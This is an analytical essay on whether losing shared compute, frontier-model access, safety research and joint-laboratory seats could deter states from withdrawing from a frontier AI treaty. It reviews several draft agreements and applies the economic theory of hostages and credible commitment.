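# Shared compute and joint research access as benefits forfeited on leaving an AI treaty

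## How losing benefits could make leaving an AI treaty costly

Researchers have proposed several treaties under which states would limit or supervise the development of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Under some of these proposals, states that accept the limits would receive benefits such as computing time, access to the best models, safety research, and places in a joint laboratory. Members could withdraw these benefits from a state that leaves. No treaty of this kind is in force, so we don't know whether the threat of losing the benefits would keep states from leaving.

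Suppose a middling member state gives notice that it is leaving. When its withdrawal takes effect, its researchers lose their accounts on a shared computing cluster and their access to the newest model from an AI company in another member country. Its scientists also have to leave a joint laboratory abroad. These losses are a serious problem for them, and they will presumably complain to their government. But the state still has its own chips, everything its scientists learned at the laboratory, and every file they copied before the deadline. It is also no longer bound by the treaty's limits, which may be why it left.

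A *membership benefit* is something a treaty gives to its members and can deny to others. The *exit gain* is what a state expects to win by leaving, before subtracting any lost benefits. Roughly, the threat of losing benefits deters a state from leaving if those benefits are worth more to it than the exit gain, a condition that the theory of commitment makes exact.

### Why treaties let states leave

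Forbidding withdrawal might seem simpler than making it costly, and international law comes close to doing so when a treaty has no exit clause. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, then allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a party that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, as the legal scholar Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*.

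States usually include an exit clause in their treaties. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Koremenos and Nau that found one in 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 agreements. But more than half of the security agreements, which are probably the most similar to an AI treaty, had none. Most of the sampled treaties were between two states, so the percentages may not apply to a large multilateral agreement.

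Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. If a state can get out of a treaty that turns out badly, it is more willing to sign and will accept deeper commitments. It can also leave openly instead of staying in and cheating. But the clause also lets a state walk out later, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to invest in complying themselves. So negotiators look for an exit that is neither too easy nor too hard. Making a state forfeit benefits when it leaves is one way to set that difficulty while keeping exit legal.

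Withdrawals from treaties are uncommon, but they do happen. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of those agreements, or 3.5 per cent, lost any members, so the withdrawals were concentrated in a small share of treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises the concern that withdrawals from an AI treaty could cluster in this way, with one state leaving to race ahead on AI and others following it.

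Leaving most treaties gives a state back some freedom of action, but leaving a treaty on frontier AI might also give it a lead in a technology that its rivals have agreed to hold back. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In its exit scenario, a non-member that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and the members want to be free to stay ahead. Finke therefore recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That notice period is short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. Without such an outside rival, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

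A member could also use the withdrawal clause to start a race of its own. On Finke's pessimistic assumptions, in which no state can halt another's AI development, little would stop it. Great powers would be "bound by only minor material factors", and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The history that Finke surveys gives little reason to rely on reputation. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to develop defences that the treaty restricted. It also left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined, and then gave notice of withdrawal again. Benefits that members forfeit by leaving are meant to give them a stronger material reason to stay.

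### Withdrawal, suspension and exclusion

*Withdrawal*, which lawyers also call denunciation, means that a state ends its membership by its own act. A treaty with many members normally continues among the rest, but a treaty between two states ends when either withdraws. This matters for AI because some proposals start with an agreement between the United States and China. If one of them left, there would be no remaining group to exclude it from, though the two could still dispute who keeps the shared assets.

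*Suspension* means that a member loses rights for a time but remains a member. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* uses *escape* for a different case, in which a state puts its own duties on hold under a clause that permits this. *Exclusion* means that other parties end a state's participation, whatever the state wants.

A forfeiture clause could easily fail because of timing. Every party's obligations continue during the notice period, and these would seem to include supplying benefits to the state that is leaving. A state on twelve months' notice would then have twelve months of computing time in which to train, download and copy. The Vienna Convention also protects rights and legal situations that arose under a treaty before it ended, and a leaver might cite this to keep a licence or dataset it had already received. States can write different rules on both points, and drafters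 who want a leaver to lose these benefits in practice would have to do so.

One option is to suspend benefits on the day a state gives notice that it will leave. The state would then lose the benefits while it could still change its mind, since it can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. North Korea revoked its notice in 1993 after announcing that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Early suspension may seem harsh, however, because it penalises a state for using a right the treaty gives it.

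### The four benefits

*Pooled compute* is AI computing capacity that several states fund or control together. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where states pool resources for research. The data centre's operator controls access, and the host country's government has authority over the operator. Researchers use the machines over a network, so the operator can cut them off at any time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Pooled compute is the best case for forfeiture, but only while the departing state does not hold the hardware. If the treaty shares compute by shipping chips to each member, a state that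 leaves keeps its chips. Some researchers have proposed that members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that they could still cut off a state that leaves, but Finke does not assume that such a system will exist.

Users can reach a frontier model through an application such as a chatbot, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Either way, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can refuse further requests, and the government that regulates the developer also has control over access. Companies already restrict access by country. Dennis and colleagues note that, as of January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in several places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Individuals, at least, can sometimes get around these restrictions by using virtual private networks to disguise their location.

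A member loses less by leaving if it has received the *trained weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because nobody can recall its copy and it can keep running the model on suitable hardware. Anyone, member or not, can also download open models, whose weights are published. Dennis and colleagues found the best open models relatively close to the best closed ones when they wrote. The closer they are, the less a departing member loses along with its account access.

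Withholding safety research, meaning work on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, looks like a weak threat against a country considering leaving. Researchers and their institutions decide who first sees a result, but they mostly lose control of it once they share it. The remaining members could still withhold future findings, unpublished test results and accident reports. They may not want to, because a badly controlled AI system in the leaver's country could harm everyone else. States do share safety information with rivals for this kind of reason. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States passing satellite tracking data to China to prevent collisions in orbit.

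The last benefit is a place in a joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe two proposed laboratories, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Each would have the sole right to develop models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The laboratory's governing body and its host state would control who gets in. Scientists can use the equipment and talk with colleagues only while they work there, but they keep the skills they learn when they go home. Much of this skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn through practice and contact with experts and which documents do not fully convey.

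A seat at the only laboratory allowed to build frontier models is worth a lot to a member that cannot lawfully build them at home. But the ban no longer binds a state that has left the treaty, so if that state has the means to build its own models, the seat loses much of its value to it upon leaving.

A state that leaves an AI treaty loses the benefits it uses day by day but keeps those it can carry away. These *retained benefits* weaken the threat of forfeiture because the state has less to lose by leaving and is better equipped to continue alone. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which encourages the laggard to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. A treaty that shares benefits members can keep could therefore increase the gain from leaving that it was trying to outweigh.

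A state that leaves the treaty would keep what it learned from joint research, but losing the shared compute could make some of that knowledge less useful. Knowing how to train a large model is of limited use without chips and data. The effect would be strongest on states with little compute of their own.

### Is the loss large enough, and can anyone impose it?

Whether forfeiture is worth writing into a treaty depends partly on whether the loss is large enough to deter members from leaving. The size of the loss depends on the *replacement cost*, the money and time that a leaver needs to supply a lost benefit itself or obtain it elsewhere. For a state with few chips and no frontier developer, that cost could be enormous. It might be close to zero for a *leading AI state*, one that can build frontier models with its own firms and computing capacity. Today that means the United States and,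 behind it, China. The shared cluster might well be in the United States, and the models might belong to American companies, so if the United States left the treaty, the other members could be the ones to lose access.

Scholefield and colleagues present sharing AI resources mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. That is reasonable, but exit by states at the forefront would do more damage.

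Even a state that depends on shared compute might have less to lose by leaving than it first appears. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could break their promises or use access to extract concessions, leaving recipients worse off than if they had never relied on that access. A cautious government will therefore keep some chips of its own, which would make losing the shared ones less harmful.

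Shared compute could create domestic opposition to leaving an AI treaty. Nzelibe (2025), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that countries are most likely to withdraw from treaties whose negotiators met no conflict among domestic groups, because no hardened interest group is then ready to defend them. Laboratories and companies that rely on a shared cluster might become such a group. The argument fits them imperfectly, because the defenders Nzelibe describes formed during a political fight over the treaty, while cluster users would emerge afterwards and may have no experience of political fights.

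The threat of losing access also depends on whether someone can carry it out. They need both the physical ability and the legal right to close a departing member's account. They then have to follow through even when that member is an ally or a large customer, or offers a side deal to keep its access.

No state has left an AI treaty with a forfeiture clause, so all the evidence on both questions is indirect. Draft agreements show what their designers would take from a state that leaves, but not whether states would sign or obey. Theory and simulation can identify the conditions under which a threat should work, given assumptions about costs that nobody has measured. Evidence of how states actually behave comes from the histories of CERN, Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), the ITER fusion project, and Switzerland's time outside EU research programmes, but in none of these cases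 could a state gain a lead in AI by leaving. Statistics on Russian science after 2022 can help estimate the damage from being cut off, though exclusion after an invasion differs from a choice to leave. Past technology cut-offs bear on whether access can be withdrawn effectively, and estimates of the scale of the benefits bear on whether losing them would matter to Washington or Beijing.

Most of this evidence shows more clearly when the threat of losing benefits fails than when it works. The failure is obvious when a state leaves anyway, but a state that stays rarely announces that it considered leaving and decided it would lose too much. Observers therefore usually can't tell whether the threat deterred it or it never wanted to leave.

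## What draft AI agreements give members and take from leavers

Several AI treaties drafted by researchers are detailed enough to show what a member would lose by leaving. In most of them, the main benefit is permission to buy or keep AI chips. Access to other countries' models gets less attention, and joint safety research gets very little. Exit terms range from surrendering every large computing cluster to none at all. The United States, whose exit would be among the most damaging, usually controls the benefits or can veto their removal.

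### Permission to keep chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the harshest exit terms. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members could not train a new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model. Members would also have to put every chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

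In return, members could go on making AI chips, owning them and running existing models on them without facing sanctions or force from other members. The drafters call this a positive incentive to join. A country that already has AI data centres would only be keeping what it had, on worse terms, so the benefit is attractive only compared with being outside the agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow only members to own or operate chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence.

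Members would also find it easier to buy new chips. MIRI's draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales between members and a presumption of denial for sales to outsiders. China could benefit a lot, since the United States has restricted its purchases of advanced chips since October 2022. If the United States relaxed its controls to match the treaty, China would risk losing access to foreign chips by leaving.

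The draft contains less about sharing. Its articles on chips do not require any member to share a computing cluster, although a MIRI post explaining the draft describes access to the coalition's clusters as a "natural carrot" for states that want to use AI for socially beneficial purposes. Members would get each other's models only if the owner agreed. The version on the book's website lets states contribute voluntarily to joint safety research. So the only benefit the draft secures is computing, and most of that would be the member's own.

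A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition that also appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either move all its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the coalition's Executive Council approved, or permanently disable them. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It has almost the same wording but puts an international agency in charge instead of the coalition. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that these terms go beyond anything they readily found in past treaties.

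For the United States, leaving on these terms would mean destroying or shipping abroad nearly all of its AI data centres. That is a far bigger loss than losing access to a shared cluster, but the draft relies mainly on the leaver to carry it out. Until it does, the chips remain on its own soil. By the figures in MIRI's draft, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit. A data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, running equally efficiently, would reach it in under three hours. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, some 3,000 times the limit. The inspectors on site would presumably notice, but they couldn't physically stop a government determined to carry on.

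If the coalition couldn't switch the chips off remotely, it would have to rely on what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, and they start after milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans have failed. The coalition could still use them after a state had left. So the threat of attack is the main deterrent here, and the loss of benefits adds little. The drafters point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

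The methods the treaty text permits for checking how members use their chips include one that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. But this method is optional, and the drafters think secure on-chip controls could take two to five years to develop. The council also starts with only two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could veto switching off its own chips.

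The drafters also suggest stronger measures, any of which would bypass the veto, but they left these out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters, which would let either country permanently shut down the other's. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

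A leaver might also recover part of what it had given up. The draft doesn't stop non-members from renting time over the internet on chips in member countries for permitted purposes. A state that had surrendered all its clusters could therefore keep running existing models on rented chips. The drafters mention that the coalition could later ban this, along with non-members' access to models through APIs.

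The Executive Council would also decide whether a member had broken the rules, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has a fifteen-member council that decides most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no veto. There is good reason to doubt that the United States would join, because that council could vote to penalise it.

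MIRI argues that staying outside the agreement and racing alone would be "a visible, difficult, losing bet", because the coalition would control the chips, the factories and the cloud services. The same reasoning would apply to a state that left. I think the argument is sound for a country that imports all its chips, provided that the coalition's leaders fear superintelligence enough to keep enforcing the embargo. It is much weaker for the United States or China, because they would be running the embargo.

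### Shares in a joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries develop frontier AI together rather than halt its development. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter for chip-making. Others, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10^27 operations. They would receive votes, a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips.

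An outside country that respected the training limit and didn't attack members would be "in good standing". It could buy access to some of the project's models through an API, trade in AI products and collect a small share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, and members would shut it out of AI-related trade.

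The proposal's plain-English treaty text has no article on withdrawal, so the consequences of leaving have to be inferred from the lists of benefits. If Canada left but kept to the training limit, it would presumably become a non-member in good standing. It would lose its votes and the right to buy frontier chips, but have API access and a little of the profit. It is unclear whether it would keep the shares it had paid for. If Canada then began a frontier training run, it would lose its remaining benefits.

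This puts a large penalty on racing and a modest one on leaving. That seems sensible, because a state that leaves but doesn't race does limited harm. But the other members couldn't impose the larger penalty until the leaver was already training.

None of this would do much to keep the United States in the agreement. It would own 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be sold. Votes would be allocated by equity, so the other members could never outvote the United States, even on whether it had broken the agreement.

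The United States might even be able to make major decisions, such as those on enforcement, on its own. The treaty text requires two-thirds of the votes for these decisions. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. Elsewhere in the proposal, Forethought prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text omits that condition.

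Forethought's proposal relies mainly on physical safeguards against an American exit. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the trained weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine founders, so four refusals would lock the United States out. The treaty text includes only the split in data centres.

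Dividing the model's weights among the founders is probably the cleverest forfeiture mechanism in any of these designs. To cut off a leaver, the other founders would only have to refuse to cooperate, without taking anything back. This would fail if the leaver had already copied the decrypted weights. Kill switches are cruder, because using one would disable machines that the other members had helped to pay for. If each founder could use the switch alone, any one of them, such as New Zealand, could also shut down the project over an unrelated dispute.

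### Chip imports in exchange for safeguards

A treaty could also offer access to chips without any joint project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the NPT. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and members would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that didn't meet them. A country that fell short would lose these imports but could regain them by complying again. Only a few suppliers would need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

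Belfield thinks the threat would remain effective because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that old ones fall behind within years or even months, and a country that cannot buy replacements can no longer compete. This argument depends on chips continuing to improve. MIRI's draft would restrict research into better AI chips and manufacturing methods, so a leaver's old chips would stay competitive for longer, until they wore out.

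An embargo on new chips also takes time to have an effect, because a state that leaves the treaty still has the chips it has already installed. Losing access to the next generation may not worry it much if it believes that one big training run on the current generation will give it a decisive lead.

Belfield considers speeding up the cut-off with chips whose built-in processor needs a certificate that another party regularly renews. Without the certificate, the chip would slow down or stop. Belfield treats this as a feature for future chips. Engineers would first have to develop it without making the chips too expensive or less secure.

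Belfield also acknowledges that export restrictions encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and algorithms that need less computing power. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the hierarchy between suppliers and customers, as many states resent the one in the NPT.

Belfield separately proposes a frontier AI project run by the United States, its allies and their companies, to share the cost of clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield's closest comparison is the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet. Its partners fall into three tiers based on how much they pay, and the tier affects how much technology they receive and how early they get their aircraft. An AI project with tiers could demote an unreliable partner without expelling it, although Belfield cites the F-35 as an example of cost-sharing, not discipline.

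*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closest to describing the loss of pooled compute as a formal penalty. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, focuses mainly on countries that have few chips. Under the proposal, a multilateral body would respond to a first breach with closer monitoring. If the breach continued, it would suspend the state's certification, limiting its connections to supervised computing infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations could lead to export controls and "loss of access to governed compute pools".

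This is a penalty for breaking the rules while inside the system, and Gomes doesn't extend it to a state that lawfully withdraws. The body could not impose the last step itself. As with nuclear export controls, the states that own the computers would have to act together, so the penalty would depend on their willingness to turn away a customer or an ally.

Gomes also warns that users who lose access and have no supervised alternative turn to smuggled chips, less transparent suppliers and models they can run on their own machines. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At the price MIRI gives for H100s, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 of them, or a twentieth of a data centre with 100,000. Smuggling on that scale wouldn't replace a frontier cluster, but it could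 supply a good deal of ordinary use that the treaty's inspectors would no longer see.

### Cutting off the United States

The other members do have one serious threat against Washington: they could stop supplying its chip industry. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, and two of the three main makers of the memory used in AI chips are South Korean. Forethought suggests that the supplier countries could bring the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold equipment or sell it to China instead. They could make the same threats to stop it from leaving.

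They seem unlikely to do so today. Belfield notes that these countries support American export controls partly to stay on good terms with the United States as an ally. Forethought concedes that the threats in its proposal are far from likely now, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan, home of the most important chipmaker, might therefore have no formal part in enforcing the agreement.

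Stronger technical controls would make it easier to cut off a leaver, but they could also discourage states from joining. Gomes cites researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using chips that contain one. Gomes would therefore require several governments to approve any shutdown. That protects members from a single hostile government, but a leaver with a few allies could also use the rule to block its own punishment.

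### Conditional access in practice

The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty comes with the statement "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law", and Forethought expects most of the specifics of its own draft to be wrong. These drafts can include any exit terms because no government has to accept them. The existing arrangements that governments have agreed to are less ambitious.

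The NPT is the main treaty the drafters borrow from. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return can obtain nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't meet International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. The treaty has therefore tied access to a valuable technology to compliance for decades. However, it permits trade rather than giving members a share in a common facility, and it did not stop North Korea from leaving.

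For AI chips, the closest working examples are American regulations. Gomes describes a 2007 programme that lets approved foreign organisations receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each purchase if they accept monitoring. In January 2025 the United States extended this approach to AI chips worldwide, with caps on computing power for each country and easier terms for approved data centres, but it withdrew the rule in May. A government deciding whether to rely on American chips under a treaty would have to consider that the terms might change just as quickly.

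In August 2025 the US government also agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. The deal required no safety commitment from the buyer. If suppliers of chips under an AI treaty were open to similar deals, a state that had left might be able to buy back much of what it had forfeited.

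## The hostage theory of commitment applied to treaty benefits

A promise is easier to believe when its maker would lose something by breaking it. In the theory of commitment, the thing at stake is called a *hostage*, even when it is money or machinery rather than a person. The theory suits treaties because no court can make a powerful state keep its word. *Contract Law and the State of Nature* (Kronman 1985) borrows the term "state of nature" from philosophy to describe dealings that no state enforces.

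*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) introduces the subject with an example that the economist Thomas Schelling gave in 1960. A kidnapper loses her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but she is afraid that he will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but she has no reason to believe him. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, or to do something shameful in front of her, so that she can expose him if he talks.

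The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to business contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A manufacturer that buys special equipment to supply one customer will lose much of its investment if the customer cancels. It can offer a lower price if the customer would also lose something by canceling. Williamson distinguished pledges like this, which support cooperation, from threats, which are made in conflict. A forfeiture clause in a treaty is partly both, because states accept it in advance to make their promises believable, but a government that later wants to leave will see it as a threat.

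### The trust game

Raub analyses hostages with a simple game in which one player decides whether to trust the other, who then honours or abuses that trust. In an AI treaty, the first player could be a group of members deciding whether to limit their own AI development in exchange for another state's promise to do the same. The second player would be that state. The payoffs below are invented but have the same ranking as Raub's.

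| Outcome | Other members get | The state gets |
|---|---|---|
| The others don't trust the state, so there is no treaty | 0 | 0 |
| The others trust the state, and it stays | 5 | 5 |
| The others trust the state, and it leaves to race ahead | −5 | 12 |

We can solve the game by starting from the last move. If the others have trusted the state, it can get 5 by staying or 12 by leaving, so it leaves. The others can work this out, so they never trust it. Everyone ends up with 0, although both sides could have had 5.

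Suppose the state can post a hostage before the others decide whether to trust it, and loses the hostage only if they trust it and it then leaves. If the hostage is worth 8 to the state, leaving brings 12 − 8 = 4, which is less than the 5 it gets by staying, so it stays. The others can see this, so they trust it. Posting the hostage raises the state's own payoff from 0 to 5, so it does so voluntarily. A hostage worth only 6 would not be enough, because leaving would still bring 6, which is more than 5.

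In general, the state stays if H > T − C, where H is the value of the hostage to the state, T is its payoff from leaving, and C is its payoff from staying. T − C is the exit gain, here 7. The hostage's value to the other members doesn't affect this decision.

This simple game implies that a state would post a hostage of any size, since it never expects to lose it. Raub finds that implausible, and in a fuller version of the model the second player can also lose the hostage through bad luck, for example if inspectors mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one. Suppose a state that keeps its promises still has a 10 per cent chance of losing its hostage. It gains 5 from the treaty, so it would refuse to post anything worth more than 50. The smallest hostage that works also rises, from 7 to about 7.8, because staying in the treaty no longer guarantees that the state keeps its hostage.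 So the harsher the penalty, the more accurate inspections need to be before a sensible government would sign.

Posting a hostage can also reveal a state's intentions. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. Someone who expects a better offer elsewhere has more to lose by moving, so an employee who moves probably doesn't expect one. Similarly, a government that planned a secret training run would lose more than others by placing its best chips abroad. If it refused, the other states would have a warning before they had risked anything.

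### How much a member must stand to lose

Two of Raub's assumptions don't hold for treaty benefits. In the simple game, a player who betrays the other always loses the hostage, and loses all of it. A state that leaves a treaty may find that the others don't carry out the cut-off, and it may be able to keep or replace part of what it had. Allowing for this, a member stays if

q × (B − R − K) > G

Here q is the member's estimate of the chance that the others will cut off its benefits if it leaves. B is the value of those benefits over the time the member would need to replace them. R is the loss it avoids by using partial substitutes, K is the benefit it keeps, and G is what it gains by leaving. The left-hand side is the deterrent.

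Suppose the benefits are worth 10 a year and would take three years to replace, so their total value over that period, B, is 30. If a state has no substitutes and would retain nothing after leaving, a 60 per cent chance of a cut-off gives a deterrent of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is enough to keep a state with an exit gain of 15 in the treaty. If the state could keep 10 of the 30, perhaps as copied weights and trained people, the deterrent would fall to 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the state would leave.

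| Case | B | R | K | q | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing kept or substituted | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Leaver keeps a third | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Leaver also has partial substitutes | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Leaver can replace everything in one year | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |

To keep the state with an exit gain of 15 in the treaty, the chance of a cut-off must be above 50 per cent in the first case and above 75 per cent in the second. If the state kept half of the 30 after leaving, its loss from even a guaranteed cut-off would only equal its exit gain. Retained benefits weaken the treaty in two ways, because they reduce what the state loses by leaving and also increase G.

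B is easy to overestimate. If members pay annual fees for their benefits, a leaver stops paying them, and that saving must be subtracted from B. B also depends on how long the leaver expects the cut-off to last. The United States imposed embargoes on grain and fertiliser after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the Soviet Union kept delivering the materials it had agreed to exchange for the fertiliser. Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, takes this as a sign that Soviet leaders expected the embargo to be ineffective and brief. The Reagan administration did lift it. A state that expects its old partners to relent after a year will count only one year of lost benefits, even if replacing those benefits would take much longer.

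Other members can also misjudge how much a government cares about the benefits it would lose. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England besieged a castle held by the minor baron John Marshal during a twelfth-century civil war. John offered to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat.

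Stephen had overestimated B, and John may well have guessed that q was low. The members of an AI treaty could also overestimate B if they judged the value of a shared cluster by how strongly a country's scientists praised it. The scientists may need the cluster badly, but their government decides whether to leave, and it may care much less. A state might also use a long notice period much as John used the three days.

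### When a lost benefit is a true hostage

Strictly speaking, most treaty benefits aren't hostages, because a hostage is handed over in advance. John Marshal handed over his son before he had to decide whether to keep his promise, whereas a member that expects computing time next year has handed over nothing. If that member leaves, the others stop supplying the computing time.

This is closer to what the economist Lester Telser called a self-enforcing agreement. Williamson (1985) explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that the only remedy in such an agreement is to end it. In Telser's model, cooperation breaks down if the parties know when their dealings will end. Neither side has a reason to keep its word in the last round, so neither has a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. An AI treaty could face a mild version of this problem if a member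 knew that its own new cluster would make the shared one unnecessary in two years.

Raub also points out that the prospect of losing future cooperation may not restrain someone who has a "golden opportunity", a chance to gain so much from one betrayal that later losses hardly matter. Hostages are supposed to help in these situations. A state that expects to win a decisive lead in AI has such an opportunity, and may think it will never need its old partners again. The threat of withholding future benefits is therefore weakest against the defection that an AI treaty most needs to prevent.

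A treaty benefit can come closer to a true hostage if members pay for it in advance. Suppose again that computing time is worth 10 a year and takes three years to replace, but that members pay a fee of 6 a year. A member that leaves gives up 30 in benefits and saves 18 in fees, so it loses only 12. If it had paid the 18 in advance with no right to a refund, it would lose the full 30. The extra 18 is its own money, which the other members already hold when it decides whether to leave.

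Prepayment only works if a member that leaves can't get its money back, so the exit terms matter as much as the amount. A cautious member will also try to avoid paying in advance. In a published comment on Smith's paper, the economist Alan Winters points out that a buyer worried about an embargo can lease equipment instead of buying it, and so not risk the purchase price. Similarly, a member that rents its share of a cluster by the month loses little by leaving.

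Members can also put something at stake without handing it to anyone. In Williamson's example, a franchise company requires each shop owner to rent the shop's land from it on a short lease. An owner who cheats on quality can lose the lease, and with it much of what they spent on the shop. Similarly, a country's institutes might spend years adapting their software and data to a shared cluster. If they couldn't easily move that work elsewhere, it would be at stake too.

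Hardware could be a stronger hostage than any of these, provided the state places it abroad and keeps replacing outdated chips. But the host would probably want the chips for itself.

### The ugly princess

Friedman illustrates this problem with a buyer who orders rice for delivery in a month. If the buyer pays a cash deposit, the seller has a new reason to cheat, because he can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy. The best hostage is therefore one that the giver treasures but the holder has no use for. Williamson imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. He should send the ugly one, since the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Economists now call this the "ugly princess" problem.

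AI chips make a risky hostage because they are valuable to the host as well as the owner. Suppose a member places chips worth 20 to it in a cluster on another member's soil, and the host could gain 15 by taking them over. The host then has a reason to find that the owner has broken the treaty, or to provoke it into leaving. It would hold back only if it expected to lose more than 15 from the damage to its reputation and to future cooperation. Williamson calls the equivalent practice in business contrived cancellation, and notes that it is hard to detect and prove. A government that sees this risk will send fewer chips or older ones.

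A hostage that nobody else wants has the opposite weakness, because the holder gains nothing by carrying out the threat. Killing William would not have helped Stephen once John had broken his word. In a summary of Williamson's 1983 article, an anonymous reader rejects the whole argument on roughly this ground, saying that the holder will execute the hostage if it benefits from doing so at the time, and otherwise won't, whatever anyone promised earlier. That seems too dismissive, since a holder may want a reputation for carrying out its threats. But the objection shows why q can't be taken for granted.

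Shared computing time and access to a company's model fall on opposite sides of this trade-off. When a leaver loses its computing time, the remaining members can share the freed capacity, so they have little reason not to cut it off. They might also welcome an excuse to cut off a small member that had done nothing wrong. A company that cuts off a leaver's access to its model loses a paying customer, so it is less tempted to do this without cause, but its threat to do so is also less credible.

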